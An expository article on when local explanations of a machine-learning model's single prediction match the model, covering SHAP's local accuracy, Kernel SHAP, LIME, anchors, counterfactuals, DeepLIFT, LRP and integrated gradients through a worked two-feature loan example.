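# Local accuracy: when explanations of a single prediction agree with the model by construction

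## What does it mean for a local explanation to be accurate?

A local explanation is a statement about why a machine-learning model gave its output for one particular input, such as why it rejected a loan application or labelled a photograph a beagle. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. Researchers turned to local explanations because many of the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, are too complicated to understand as a whole, but a single output may still have a short explanation. Most local explanations are post hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces them after the model is built, often just by feeding the model inputs and recording the outputs.

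Because the procedure is separate from the model, its explanations can be wrong about the model, which sometimes matters legally. A creditor in the United States who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Doctors also need accurate explanations to check whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, as do developers looking for the feature that caused an error.

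Some methods, including SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations, guarantee by construction that the explanation does not conflict with the model at the one input being explained. How useful this partial safeguard is depends on what "accurate" means, and people have meant at least three different things by it.

### One decision, explained three ways

For example, a lender's model, f, might score applicants on two yes-or-no features, steady income and low debt. The score is 3 if both hold, 1 if one holds and 0 if neither does. The model approves applicants who score 2 or more, so it approves only those with both features. The explained input, x, is an applicant who has both, so her score f(x) is 3.

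An additive explanation breaks that score into a base value plus one contribution per feature. Here the base value is 0, the score of an applicant with neither feature, and steady income and low debt contribute 1.5 points each, so the sum is 0 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. The contributions are equal because the model treats the two features alike. Whichever feature is added first raises the score by 1 point and the other raises it by 2, so each contributes 1.5 on average. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which produces explanations of this form, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They used the term local accuracy for the requirement that the sum exactly equal the model's output at x.

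A rule explains the decision instead of the score. Here it would be "if steady income and low debt, then approve". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as an if-then rule whose conditions the explained input meets, and for which other inputs that meet them get the same prediction with high probability. In this example the rule has to include both of the applicant's features, because neither condition alone secures approval. In models with more features, an anchor can be far shorter than the input. For one model that classified reviews as positive or negative, a review containing the words "not" and "bad" was almost certain to be classified as positive, whatever its other words were.

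The third form is the counterfactual, an altered version of x, usually a close one, for which the model gives a different output. If the applicant had had high debt, her score would have been 1 and the model would have refused her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions to the people affected, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. Several counterfactuals can hold at once. For example, the approved applicant would also have been refused with low debt and an unsteady income.

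### Three meanings of "faithful"

Someone who calls one of these explanations faithful may mean only that it has point agreement, which means that it does not contradict the model at x. For the additive explanation, point agreement is local accuracy, and it holds because the contributions add up to 3. The rule has point agreement because x satisfies it and the model approved x. The counterfactual has it because it starts from the decision the model made. A counterfactual is also valid if the model would refuse the altered applicant, which anyone who can run the model can check.

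For regional agreement, the explanation must also correctly predict the model's output for other inputs in a stated region. A claim of regional agreement means little unless the region is defined, for example as all inputs within some distance of x, all inputs that satisfy a rule, or all the applicants in last year's files.

Or the speaker may mean that the explanation correctly describes what the model relies on. The credit rule is meant to provide such a description, which is probably what most people understand by "explanation".

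Even a constant function can satisfy point agreement. If g returns 3 for every applicant, it matches the model exactly at x. It also has the additive form, with a base value of 3 and two contributions of zero, so it satisfies the local accuracy equation. SHAP would never produce this explanation, because it sets the base value separately, to the output one would expect without knowing any feature. The table shows that g is useless away from x. The last column of the table gives a different explanation, a straight-line formula fitted to all four possible applicants.

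| Applicant | Model's score | Constant | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income, low debt (x) | 3 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Steady income, high debt | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Unsteady income, low debt | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Unsteady income, high debt | 0 | 3 | −0.25 |

The constant predicts that the lender will approve everybody, which is wrong for three applicants out of four. It also misrepresents what the model relied on, because it gives both features zero credit even though losing either one would have led the lender to reject the applicant.

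The fitted line is −0.25, plus 1.5 for steady income, plus 1.5 for low debt. It has the smallest total squared error of any line over the four applicants. By contrast, it gets every decision right at the lender's threshold of 2 but no score exactly right, including the score of x. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which uses a similar method. LIME draws altered versions of x, runs the model on each, gives more weight to those closest to x, and fits a simple formula by minimising the weighted error plus a penalty for complexity. In the table's example, extra weight on x would shrink the error at x, but no finite weight would remove it, because the second favourable feature adds more to the score than the first and a straight line cannot express that.

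So an explanation can match the model at x but fail in the region around it, or do well across the region without matching the model at x. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, measure both by averaging, over a chosen set of inputs, the gap between the model's output and the output one would predict from the explanation. Local accuracy is the case where the set contains only x and the gap is zero. The constant succeeds because any function can be made to pass through a single point.

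Reliance, meaning which features the model actually uses, is different from either kind of agreement. Suppose that steady income and low debt always go together among the lender's real applicants. Then the formula "3 for steady income, otherwise 0" predicts every real applicant's score perfectly without mentioning debt. But the model still uses debt, and would give an applicant with steady income and high debt a score of 1, not 3. Conversely, the statement "the model uses both features" is correct about reliance but doesn't contain enough information to calculate any applicant's score.

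Whether an explanation is correct about reliance also depends on how it is read. Suppose an explanation names only steady income as the reason for the approval. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a selection like this can be read as a claim that the prediction depends on the named features, or as a claim that those features suffice to support it. In the loan model, the first claim is true because without steady income the score drops to 1 and the model refuses the loan. The second is false because steady income without low debt also gives a score of 1.

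Published measures of faithfulness share this ambiguity. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them in a common notation and proved, for three, that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparison inputs bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. Those choices have to depend on how the explanation is used, which seems right for reliance. Point agreement avoids most of this problem because it claims much less and needs no comparison inputs.

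### How authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness"

The literature has no settled terms for these distinctions, and papers often use the same term for different ones. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues require "local fidelity", meaning that an explanation corresponds to how the model behaves "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted", which is regional agreement. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) reserves high fidelity for explanations that "accurately designate the important features", which is a claim about reliance. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2024), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues define fidelity as the degree to which explanations approximate the model's predictions, and say that every valid counterfactual has full local fidelity by construction. This is close to point agreement, since a valid counterfactual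 gives the model's output only at x and at one altered input. They define faithfulness separately, as the degree to which a counterfactual is "consistent with what the model has learned about the data".

Authors who use such different definitions can appear to contradict each other when they do not. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) holds that no post-hoc local explanation is fully faithful to its model, whereas Altmeyer and colleagues write of "full local fidelity". These positions are compatible because the 2019 paper is concerned with the model's whole working mechanism and the later paper only with its outputs at particular inputs.

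"Local accuracy" has also been used in different senses. Lundberg and Lee mean an exact match at x. A year later, in the anchors paper, Ribeiro and colleagues called a pair of LIME explanations "locally accurate", although LIME aims for a good fit around x and, as the table shows, may not match the model at x itself. SHAP's requirement is also called "completeness". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the two terms interchangeably, but Shanklin and colleagues found other authors using "completeness" for faithfulness in general. Recent usage is not much clearer. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, defines fidelity as how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions, without saying at which inputs, and its list of fidelity measures includes two with "faithfulness" in their names.

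### Where the altered inputs come from

An additive explanation divides up the difference between a prediction and the model's output for a baseline, which is the input or set of inputs that supplies values for features treated as absent. In the loan example, the baseline was an applicant with neither feature. Methods need a baseline because most models cannot accept an input with missing values. To find out what low debt contributed, one has to replace it with another debt value and run the model again.

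The choice of baseline changes the explanation. If the baseline is instead an applicant with steady income and high debt, who scores 1, then the base value is 1, steady income contributes nothing because the baseline already has it, and low debt contributes 2. If the baseline is all four possible applicants, equally weighted, then the base value is their average score, 1.25, and each feature contributes 0.875. All three explanations add up to 3, and the arithmetic in each is correct. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a model that multiplies two numbers, and conclude that each explanation is valid relative to its own baseline because each involves a different comparison. The usual baselines they list are all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image.

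Anchors depend on a perturbation distribution, the distribution from which a method draws altered versions of x. For the shorter rule "if steady income, then approve", precision is the share of draws the model still approves when we hold steady income fixed and draw values for debt. This share can change with the distribution even when the model and the rule stay the same. If half the draws have low debt, the precision is 50% and the rule is worthless. If 96 out of 100 do, the precision is 96%, which is above the 95% threshold that Ribeiro and colleagues set in their examples.

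The sensible way to draw samples depends on the type of data. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the values named in the rule and sampled the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For text, they replaced the remaining words with random ones of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For images, they kept some patches and covered the rest with another picture, though they conceded that the resulting images were quite unrealistic.

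A counterfactual can be verified without a baseline or a distribution, by running the model on the altered inputs. For example, steady income and high debt give a score of 1. Choosing which altered applicant to report requires judgement. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that would alter the outcome, but they allow that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one, particularly if the closest one involves something she cannot change.

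## How do additive explanations reproduce the prediction exactly?

The approved applicant's contributions of 1.5 and 1.5 add up to her score of 3 because SHAP moves step by step from the baseline to her application and credits each change in the score to a feature. Along any route, these changes add up to the difference between the starting and final scores. Kernel SHAP, a faster way to estimate the same contributions, requires the contributions to have this sum. Several methods for neural networks obtain the correct sum by tracking the output through the network's arithmetic.

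### The additive form and SHAP's three properties

Lundberg and Lee write an additive explanation as a small model, g, whose inputs are switches. The switch zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present, meaning that it keeps the value it has in x, and 0 if it is absent:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

Here M is the number of features, φ₀ is the base value and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. A separate mapping turns each setting of the switches into an input the real model can accept, for instance by giving absent features their baseline values. A feature can be a single column of data or, in an image, a patch of neighbouring pixels. LIME removes a patch by filling it with the average of the pixels around it.

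Lundberg and Lee require three properties of g. Local accuracy means that g equals f(x) when the switches are set as they are for x. Missingness means that a feature absent from x, such as a measurement nobody took, contributes zero. Sarpong and Commey state missingness for any feature whose value in x equals its baseline value, so a steady income contributed nothing when the baseline applicant also had one.

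A feature's marginal effect is the change in the output when its switch goes from 0 to 1 and the other switches stay the same. The consistency axiom says that if a model changes so that this effect rises or stays the same for every combination of the other features, the feature's contribution must not fall. Suppose the lender revises its model so that low debt alone scores 2 instead of 1, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Low debt used to add 1 point without a steady income and 2 with one, and now it adds 2 in both cases. SHAP raises the contribution of low debt from 1.5 to 2 and lowers that of steady income from 1.5 to 1, so the total is still 3.

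Of these properties, only local accuracy requires the explanation to match the model's output at x. Missingness and consistency restrict how the explanation divides the total among the features.

### Why the steps add up

Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With every feature present, v is f(x), and with none present it is the base value φ₀. Now put the features in some order, switch them on one at a time, and credit each with the change it causes. With three features, the credits are:

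- feature 1 gets v({1}) − v(∅)
- feature 2 gets v({1, 2}) − v({1})
- feature 3 gets v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2})

In the sum, v({1}) and v({1, 2}) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both drop out, leaving v({1, 2, 3}) − v(∅), which is f(x) − φ₀. This is a telescoping sum. The cancellation works for any number of features and any model because it doesn't depend on how the model computes its outputs.

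For the loan applicant, with absent features set to "no", there are two orderings.

| Ordering | Steady income | Low debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first (0, then 1, then 3) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Debt first (0, then 1, then 3) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Both orderings sum to 3, so their average must as well. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. With M features there are M! orderings, and many of them repeat the same step, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of features that come before feature i:

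$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all M features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. With three features A, B and C, for example, A comes first in a third of the orderings, last in a third, second after B in a sixth, and second after C in a sixth.

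A step can also lower the prediction. Lundberg and Lee used a sickness score of 5 for a patient with only one of fever and cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, the symptom added first gets 5 and the other gets −3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 1, and these add up to the score of 2. In their 2017 user study, people who divided this score between the symptoms agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME, although the comparison used the most common answer among only 30 participants.

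Because of telescoping, the contributions add up exactly even if a program averages over only a few random orderings, as long as it uses the same ones for every feature. The individual contributions may still be far from their Shapley values. With only one ordering, the two contributions for the loan applicant would be 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. Both pairs add up to 3, so checking the sum would not reveal the error.

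### What the baseline changes

The feature contributions telescope to f(x) − φ₀, so changing the baseline changes both their total and how it is divided. With all four possible applicants as the baseline, or background, the base value was 1.25 and each feature contributed 0.875. When steady income is present and debt is drawn from the background, half the draws score 3 and half score 1, for an average of 2. Low debt alone also gives 2. In either ordering, the average score therefore rises from 1.25 to 2 to 3, so a feature gets 0.75 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, for an average of 0.875.

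We can get the same answer by explaining the score against each background applicant separately and then averaging the contributions. Steady income contributes 1.5 against an applicant with neither feature, 0 against one with steady income only, 2 against one with low debt only, and 0 against one with both. The average is again 0.875.

The contributions in an explanation depend on the background. If nine out of ten background applicants have both features and the tenth has neither, the base value is 2.7 and each feature contributes only 0.15. The model hasn't changed, and the applicant would still be refused if she lacked either feature. The contributions are small because she resembles most of the background applicants.

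Linear models are the simplest case. If a model gives 1 point plus 2 points per year in a job, an applicant with five years scores 11. If the average is three years, the base value is the average applicant's score, 7. The applicant's years in the job contribute 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, and 7 + 4 = 11. Lundberg and Lee state this rule for linear models in general, but their printed version uses the model's constant term, here 1, as the base value, which would give 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 11. The base value must also include the contribution of the average feature values, here 2 × 3 = 6.

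There is also more than one way to fill in absent features. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S, but allow a simpler approximation that draws the absent features independently of the present ones. When features are correlated, the two methods can divide the same total differently. Local accuracy holds for both, because when every feature is present, none needs to be drawn and v equals f(x).

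### How Kernel SHAP forces the sum

Computing an exact Shapley value normally requires evaluating v for all 2^M combinations of features, which becomes impractical as M grows. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor thesis at the University of Amsterdam, van Batenburg (2025) estimated that computing one exact value for a picture of a guitar would take at least 300 years, whereas an approximation produced the whole explanation in about ten minutes. Decision trees are an exception because the algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) finds their exact values quickly by following all the combinations through the tree at once.

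For other models, Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, which fits the straight-line formula g to the model's outputs by weighted regression, as LIME does. It chooses the base value and contributions that minimise the sum of π(S) × [v(S) − g(S)]² over the sets S, with the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The term with M above |S| in the denominator is the number of sets of size |S|. With four features, each set of one or three features has weight 0.25 and each set of two has weight 0.125. The denominator is zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite. Any error at either set would make the total error infinite, so the best formula has to match the model at both. This gives φ₀ = v(∅) and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M = f(x), and the second equation is local accuracy.

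A computer can't use an infinite weight directly. Instead, the program sets φ₀ to v(∅) and replaces one of the contributions with whatever remains of the total after the others. In the loan example φ₀ is 0 and φ₂ becomes 3 − φ₁. Only the two applicants with a single feature are left to fit. Each scores 1 and has weight ½, so the program minimises

½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(1 − φ₂)², which is ½(1 − φ₁)² + ½(φ₁ − 2)²

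and the minimum is at φ₁ = 1.5, the Shapley value. Without the constraint both contributions would be 1 and would add up to only 2.

Matching the model exactly at x makes the fit worse for the two applicants with only one feature. Kernel SHAP's formula predicts 1.5 for each of them, but they each score 1, so it is off by 0.5. The formula has no error for x or for the applicant with neither feature. The ordinary fitted line, which weights all four applicants equally, is off by 0.25 for every applicant, including x.

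With large finite weights, the sum comes close to the prediction but doesn't match it exactly. If a number c replaces the two infinite weights in the loan example, the error at x is 1/(4c + 2). This is 0.25 for c = ½, which gives the ordinary fitted line again, and about 0.0025 for c = 100. Lundberg and Lee let c grow without limit in their proof that Kernel SHAP recovers Shapley values. Van Batenburg points out a gap in the proof. It assumes that the best formula for finite c approaches the best formula for infinite weight as c grows, which isn't true of every minimisation problem. His own proof imposes the two equations at the start and solves the remaining regression, much as the software does.

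In practice, Kernel SHAP runs the model on only a sample of the combinations. The constraint still makes the sum exact, however small the sample, so sampling error affects only how the total is divided among the features.

### DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients

Kernel SHAP only needs to be able to run the model. Other methods use the inside of a neural network, and a network small enough to follow by hand can compute the loan score. If each feature is 1 when the applicant has it and 0 when she does not, then

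score = income + debt + max(0, income + debt − 1)

The last term is a ReLU, a common unit in neural networks that outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Here it adds the extra point when both features are present.

**DeepLIFT** runs the network on both x and a baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls DeepLIFT's central requirement "summation-to-delta", meaning that the contributions to a unit must add up to that unit's difference. At the output, the contributions therefore sum to f(x) minus the baseline's output. In a linear part of the network, each input contributes its weight times its own difference, and constants such as the −1 cancel because they are the same in both runs. For a ReLU, the factor under one of DeepLIFT's rules is the change in the unit's output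 divided by the change in its input. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes, the method multiplies these factors along each route through the network and adds up the routes.

Compared with an applicant who has neither feature, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½. Each feature contributes half a point through the ReLU and 1 point through its direct connection to the output, for a total of 1.5. The two contributions add up to the full difference of 3 because every part of the network has a rule that passes on its whole difference. The sum also depends on which contributions are included. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier account of DeepLIFT, states the property for a set of units that is enough to compute the output and has no redundant members. Adding the ReLU's own contribution of 1 to those of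 the two features would give 4, because the features' contributions already include it.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, begins with the output itself and passes it backwards. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance, R, and the unit shares all of it among the units that feed into it. Because no unit gains or loses any, the total is the same in every layer and the inputs' relevances add up to f(x), as *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) explains. The basic rule shares relevance in proportion to what each unit fed in:

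$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

where z_jk is the activation of unit j times the weight of its connection to unit k. In the loan network, the output's 3 points divide into 1 for each feature's direct connection and 1 for the ReLU. The ReLU splits its point equally between the features, so each ends up with 1.5.

That calculation left out the ReLU's constant, −1. The ReLU's input is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so if the constant is included, the ReLU's one point divides into 1, 1 and −1. The features then have 2 points each and sum to 4, and the missing −1 belongs to the constant, which isn't a feature of the applicant. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that a standard definition of LRP allows constants, or "biases", to take relevance. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) therefore gives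 two conditions for an exact sum: the sharing rule must not lose relevance, and biases must not receive any. Training the network with all its biases at zero ensures the second condition.

A popular variant breaks the first condition by adding a small number, ε, to the denominator, which keeps the shares from becoming enormous when the denominator is near zero. With ε = 0.1, the loan network's output unit would pass on 3 × 3/3.1, or about 2.90 of its 3 points. The 2017 paper's proof assumes that ε is small enough to ignore, which is required for conservation. Some recent work uses larger values. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies ε = 0.1, which it calls relatively large, at every layer to get smoother explanations, so its scores are unlikely to sum exactly to the output.

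LRP's contributions add up to f(x), with a base value of zero, while DeepLIFT's add up to f(x) minus the output for an actual baseline input. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with the baseline activation of every unit fixed at zero. The two totals agree for the loan network because an applicant with neither feature scores 0, but they can differ for other networks.

**Integrated gradients** moves from the baseline x′ to x in a straight line and changes all the features together. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines the contribution of feature i as its total change along the line times its average gradient there:

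$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 r_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here rᵢ(α) is the gradient for feature i, the rate at which the output changes as that feature alone changes, measured a fraction α of the way from the baseline to x. Over a tiny stretch of the line, the output changes by the sum, over all features, of each feature's rate times its change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up these changes along the whole line gives f(x) − f(x′), like a telescoping sum with infinitely many steps. The paper calls this property completeness.

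On the line from neither feature to both, the loan network's ReLU is off for the first half and on for the second. Each feature's rate is 1 and then 2, so its contribution is 1.5. The ReLU has a kink exactly halfway, where it has no single rate, but one point adds nothing to an integral. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) therefore assumes only that the function is differentiable almost everywhere. The output must also change without jumps along the line. If a decision tree jumped between scores at fixed thresholds, its rate would be zero everywhere else, so both contributions would be 0 when they should sum to 3. Software replaces the integral with a finite number of steps, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey, so users usually see a close approximation to the exact sum.

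As with SHAP, the method can use several baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that when these are drawn at random, the contributions sum to f(x) minus the average output for the baselines. The same paper points out that DeepLIFT can give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how the network is built. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same contributions because it depends only on the function.

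Completeness holds for any smooth route from x′ to x, or any route made of several straight pieces, because the total is the same as for the straight line. Raising income from 0 to 1 and then debt from 0 to 1 gives contributions of 1 for income and 2 for debt, which matches the "income first" ordering. Shapley values with a single baseline are therefore an average over routes that change one feature at a time, whereas integrated gradients uses a single straight route that changes all the features together.

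The two methods agree on the loan applicant because her features play identical roles. They differ for a model that multiplies income by the square of debt. When both features go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives ⅓ to income and ⅔ to debt, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Both pairs sum to the model's output of 1.

### Do the three properties single out Shapley values?

Lundberg and Lee's best-known theorem states that the only additive explanation with local accuracy, missingness and the consistency axiom is the one whose contributions are the Shapley values. They concluded that every additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy, the consistency axiom or both. The theorem adapts a 1985 result about cooperative games by the economist H. Peyton Young. Young's result also required symmetry, meaning that two players with the same effect in every combination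 must get the same share. Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they thought the consistency axiom implied it.

Van Batenburg's thesis shows that an explanation method can satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency and still give different contributions to features that the model treats identically. His counterexample adds the features in the same order for every model, as in the "debt first" row of the loan table. Each contribution is the change in output when that feature is added, so the contributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and local accuracy holds. Missingness holds because absent features get zero by definition. Consistency holds because each contribution is a single marginal effect, which can't fall if all of the feature's marginal effects rise or stay the same. The thesis uses a model with outputs of 3, 1, 1 and 0, the same as the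 loan scores, and the two features get contributions of 2 and 1 even though the model treats them identically.

His corrected theorem adds symmetry as a property and applies both symmetry and the consistency axiom only to the features present in x. Without that restriction, the properties can contradict each other. Suppose two features have the same effect in every combination, but one of them is absent from x. Missingness sets the absent feature's attribution to zero, and symmetry then sets the present one's to zero too, so neither can account for the model's output.

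Van Batenburg's thesis also finds a mistake in the formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, which applies the weights to sets that already contain the feature instead of the sets before it is added. In van Batenburg's example, the formula gives two contributions of ½, which sum to 1, although the output is 2 and the base value is 0. Lundberg and Lee give the correct weights in the same paper when they describe earlier uses of Shapley values.

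Bachelor theses are not normally peer reviewed, but this counterexample is short enough to check by hand and appears to be right. Shapley values still sum to the prediction, so local accuracy is unaffected. But anyone who argues for Shapley values from these properties also has to argue for symmetry, which is probably easy to accept when a model really does treat two features alike. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still states the theorem with the original three properties.

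The corrected theorem also weakens an argument about decision trees. The Saabas method follows an input down a tree and credits each feature with the change in average output where the tree splits on it. It considers the features in a single order, so their contributions sum exactly to the difference between the prediction and the tree's average output. Lundberg and colleagues reasoned that Saabas values must violate the consistency axiom because they differ from Shapley values. That doesn't follow from the corrected theorem, since contributions computed from a fixed ordering also differ from Shapley values but satisfy the axiom.

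Their conclusion is still correct, because the Saabas ordering comes from the tree and can change when the model does. They also report direct examples of violations. Suppose a tree for the loan scores, with the four applicants in equal numbers, splits on debt first. The average goes from 1.25 to 2 to 3, and steady income gets 1. The lender then adds 0.1 to the score of everyone with a steady income. Income now separates the applicants slightly better than debt does, so a new tree is likely to split on income first. In that tree, the average starts at 1.3 and rises to 2.1 at the income split, so steady income gets only 0.8, even though its effect has grown in every combination. SHAP's contribution for steady income rises from 0.875 to 0.925.

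Uniqueness claims for integrated gradients have had similar problems. The 2019 paper on feature relevance repeats a theorem that integrated gradients is the only single-route method that treats symmetric features alike, but adds that averages over several routes can do so too. Shapley values are one such average. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove replacements with different sets of requirements. One replacement requires completeness, linearity, zero attribution for features the function ignores, and a condition they call symmetric monotonicity.

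## When does an additive explanation fail to reproduce the prediction?

A LIME explanation has an intercept and one weight per feature, similar to SHAP's base value and contributions, but LIME doesn't guarantee that they add up to the model's output at x. SHAP's values do add up to that output when they are calculated, but they can seem not to if a chart leaves out the smaller contributions or a reader mistakes the scale they are on.

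### How LIME fits its line

LIME first describes x by features that a person can understand, such as the words in a review or the patches of an image. It then draws altered versions of x, runs the model on each and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. For text and images, it picks at random how many words or patches to keep, and which ones. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) describes LIME as adding random noise to each column of a numerical table, in proportion to how much that column varies in the training data.

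Each altered version, z, has a weight, π(z), and LIME chooses the line, g, that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where Ω is the penalty for complexity, D is the distance from x, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall. The default width is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features. For the penalty, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of features at K. They chose the K features with one regression method, the lasso, and then found the weights by ordinary least squares. Amparore and colleagues describe a version that uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

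LIME's fit includes the output f(x) as, at most, one data point among thousands. This point has the highest weight, 1, but the fit will still be wrong at x whenever that reduces the total error elsewhere by more. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights, error measure and penalty are heuristic choices, which don't recover the Shapley values.

In the loan example, suppose LIME draws the four possible applicants equally often. D² is then the number of features on which an applicant differs from x, and the default width gives a weight of 1 to x, 0.41 to each applicant with one favourable feature and 0.17 to the applicant with neither. The best-fitting linear model has an intercept of −0.50 and a coefficient of 1.71 for each feature, so it predicts 2.92 for x, while the original model predicts 3.

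A penalty on the feature weights can widen the gap. If we weight the four applicants equally but add a ridge penalty equal to the sum of the squared feature weights, both weights fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the prediction for x falls from 2.75 to 2. The same penalty would hardly matter with thousands of samples, because the squared errors would be a much larger part of the total. More samples don't reduce the effect of a cap on the number of features. If LIME may use only steady income, the best unweighted line is 0.5 plus 1.5 for steady income, which again predicts 2 for x.

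Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring the explanation's fit on the altered inputs and showing the result to the user. They later developed anchors partly in response to this problem.

### What an exact match costs elsewhere

We can compare several lines for the loan model by their predictions for x and their total squared error over all four applicants, this time weighting the applicants equally.

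| Line | Intercept | Weight of each feature | Prediction for x | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted fit | −0.25 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Fit with LIME's default weights | −0.50 | 1.71 | 2.92 | 0.34 |
| Best line that passes through x | −0.33 | 1.67 | 3 | 0.33 |
| SHAP, with neither feature as baseline | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.50 |

SHAP's line has the same slopes as the unweighted fit but lies 0.25 higher. This shift makes it match the model exactly at x but doubles the total squared error, so it fits the region less well overall.

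Only a third of that increase in error comes from requiring the line to match the model at x. With that requirement alone, the best-fitting line has a total squared error of 0.33. The rest of the increase, to 0.5, arises because SHAP also requires the line to match the model at the baseline.

There would be no trade-off if the model were additive. If an applicant with both features scored 2 instead of 3, one line would fit all four applicants exactly, and both SHAP and LIME without a penalty would produce it. Because no line fits the actual loan model everywhere, SHAP's line is better for accounting for every point of the applicant's score, while the fitted line is better for estimating the scores of similar applicants.

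### How far off is LIME in practice?

LIME's gap at x can be much larger than 0.08 points out of 3. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, examined an online LIME tutorial by Ribeiro that classifies iris flowers with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. LIME displayed the weights of its line but not the line's prediction, so they extracted the predictions and compared them with the forest's probabilities. In about 20% of the explanations, the two differed by more than 0.4. An error that large can make the line put x in a different class than the forest does.

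Even a modest gap matters to someone who uses the line to work out what would change the decision. In a test on credit-card data, LIME's estimates differed from the model's probabilities by 8 percentage points. White and d'Avila Garcez give the example of a neural network that gave a probability of 0.40 when LIME estimated 0.48. If the decision changes at 0.50, the probability must rise by 0.10, but LIME's line implies a rise of only 0.02. Even if the slope of the line is correct, the line understates the necessary change in a feature by a factor of five.

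White and d'Avila Garcez built their method, CLEAR, around this kind of error. CLEAR first finds the real distance from x to the decision boundary along each feature by changing that feature in small steps, with the others fixed, until the model's classification flips. It then generates 50,000 synthetic inputs, selects about 200 that lie between x and the far side of the boundary, and fits a regression to them that must pass through x and can include squares and products of features. The regression gives an estimate of each distance, and the fidelity error is the difference between the estimate and the real distance. For one patient, a network predicted a 69% probability of diabetes, and lowering glucose by 0.557 on a standardised scale would have brought that down to 50%. CLEAR's regression estimated 0.512, an error of 0.045.

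The two methods were compared on five datasets, with 100 predictions explained from each and every experiment repeated 20 times. The table gives the percentage of estimated distances with an error below 0.25.

| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR, also fitted to the boundary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26 | 80 | 80 |
| Iris | 30 | 80 | 99.8 |
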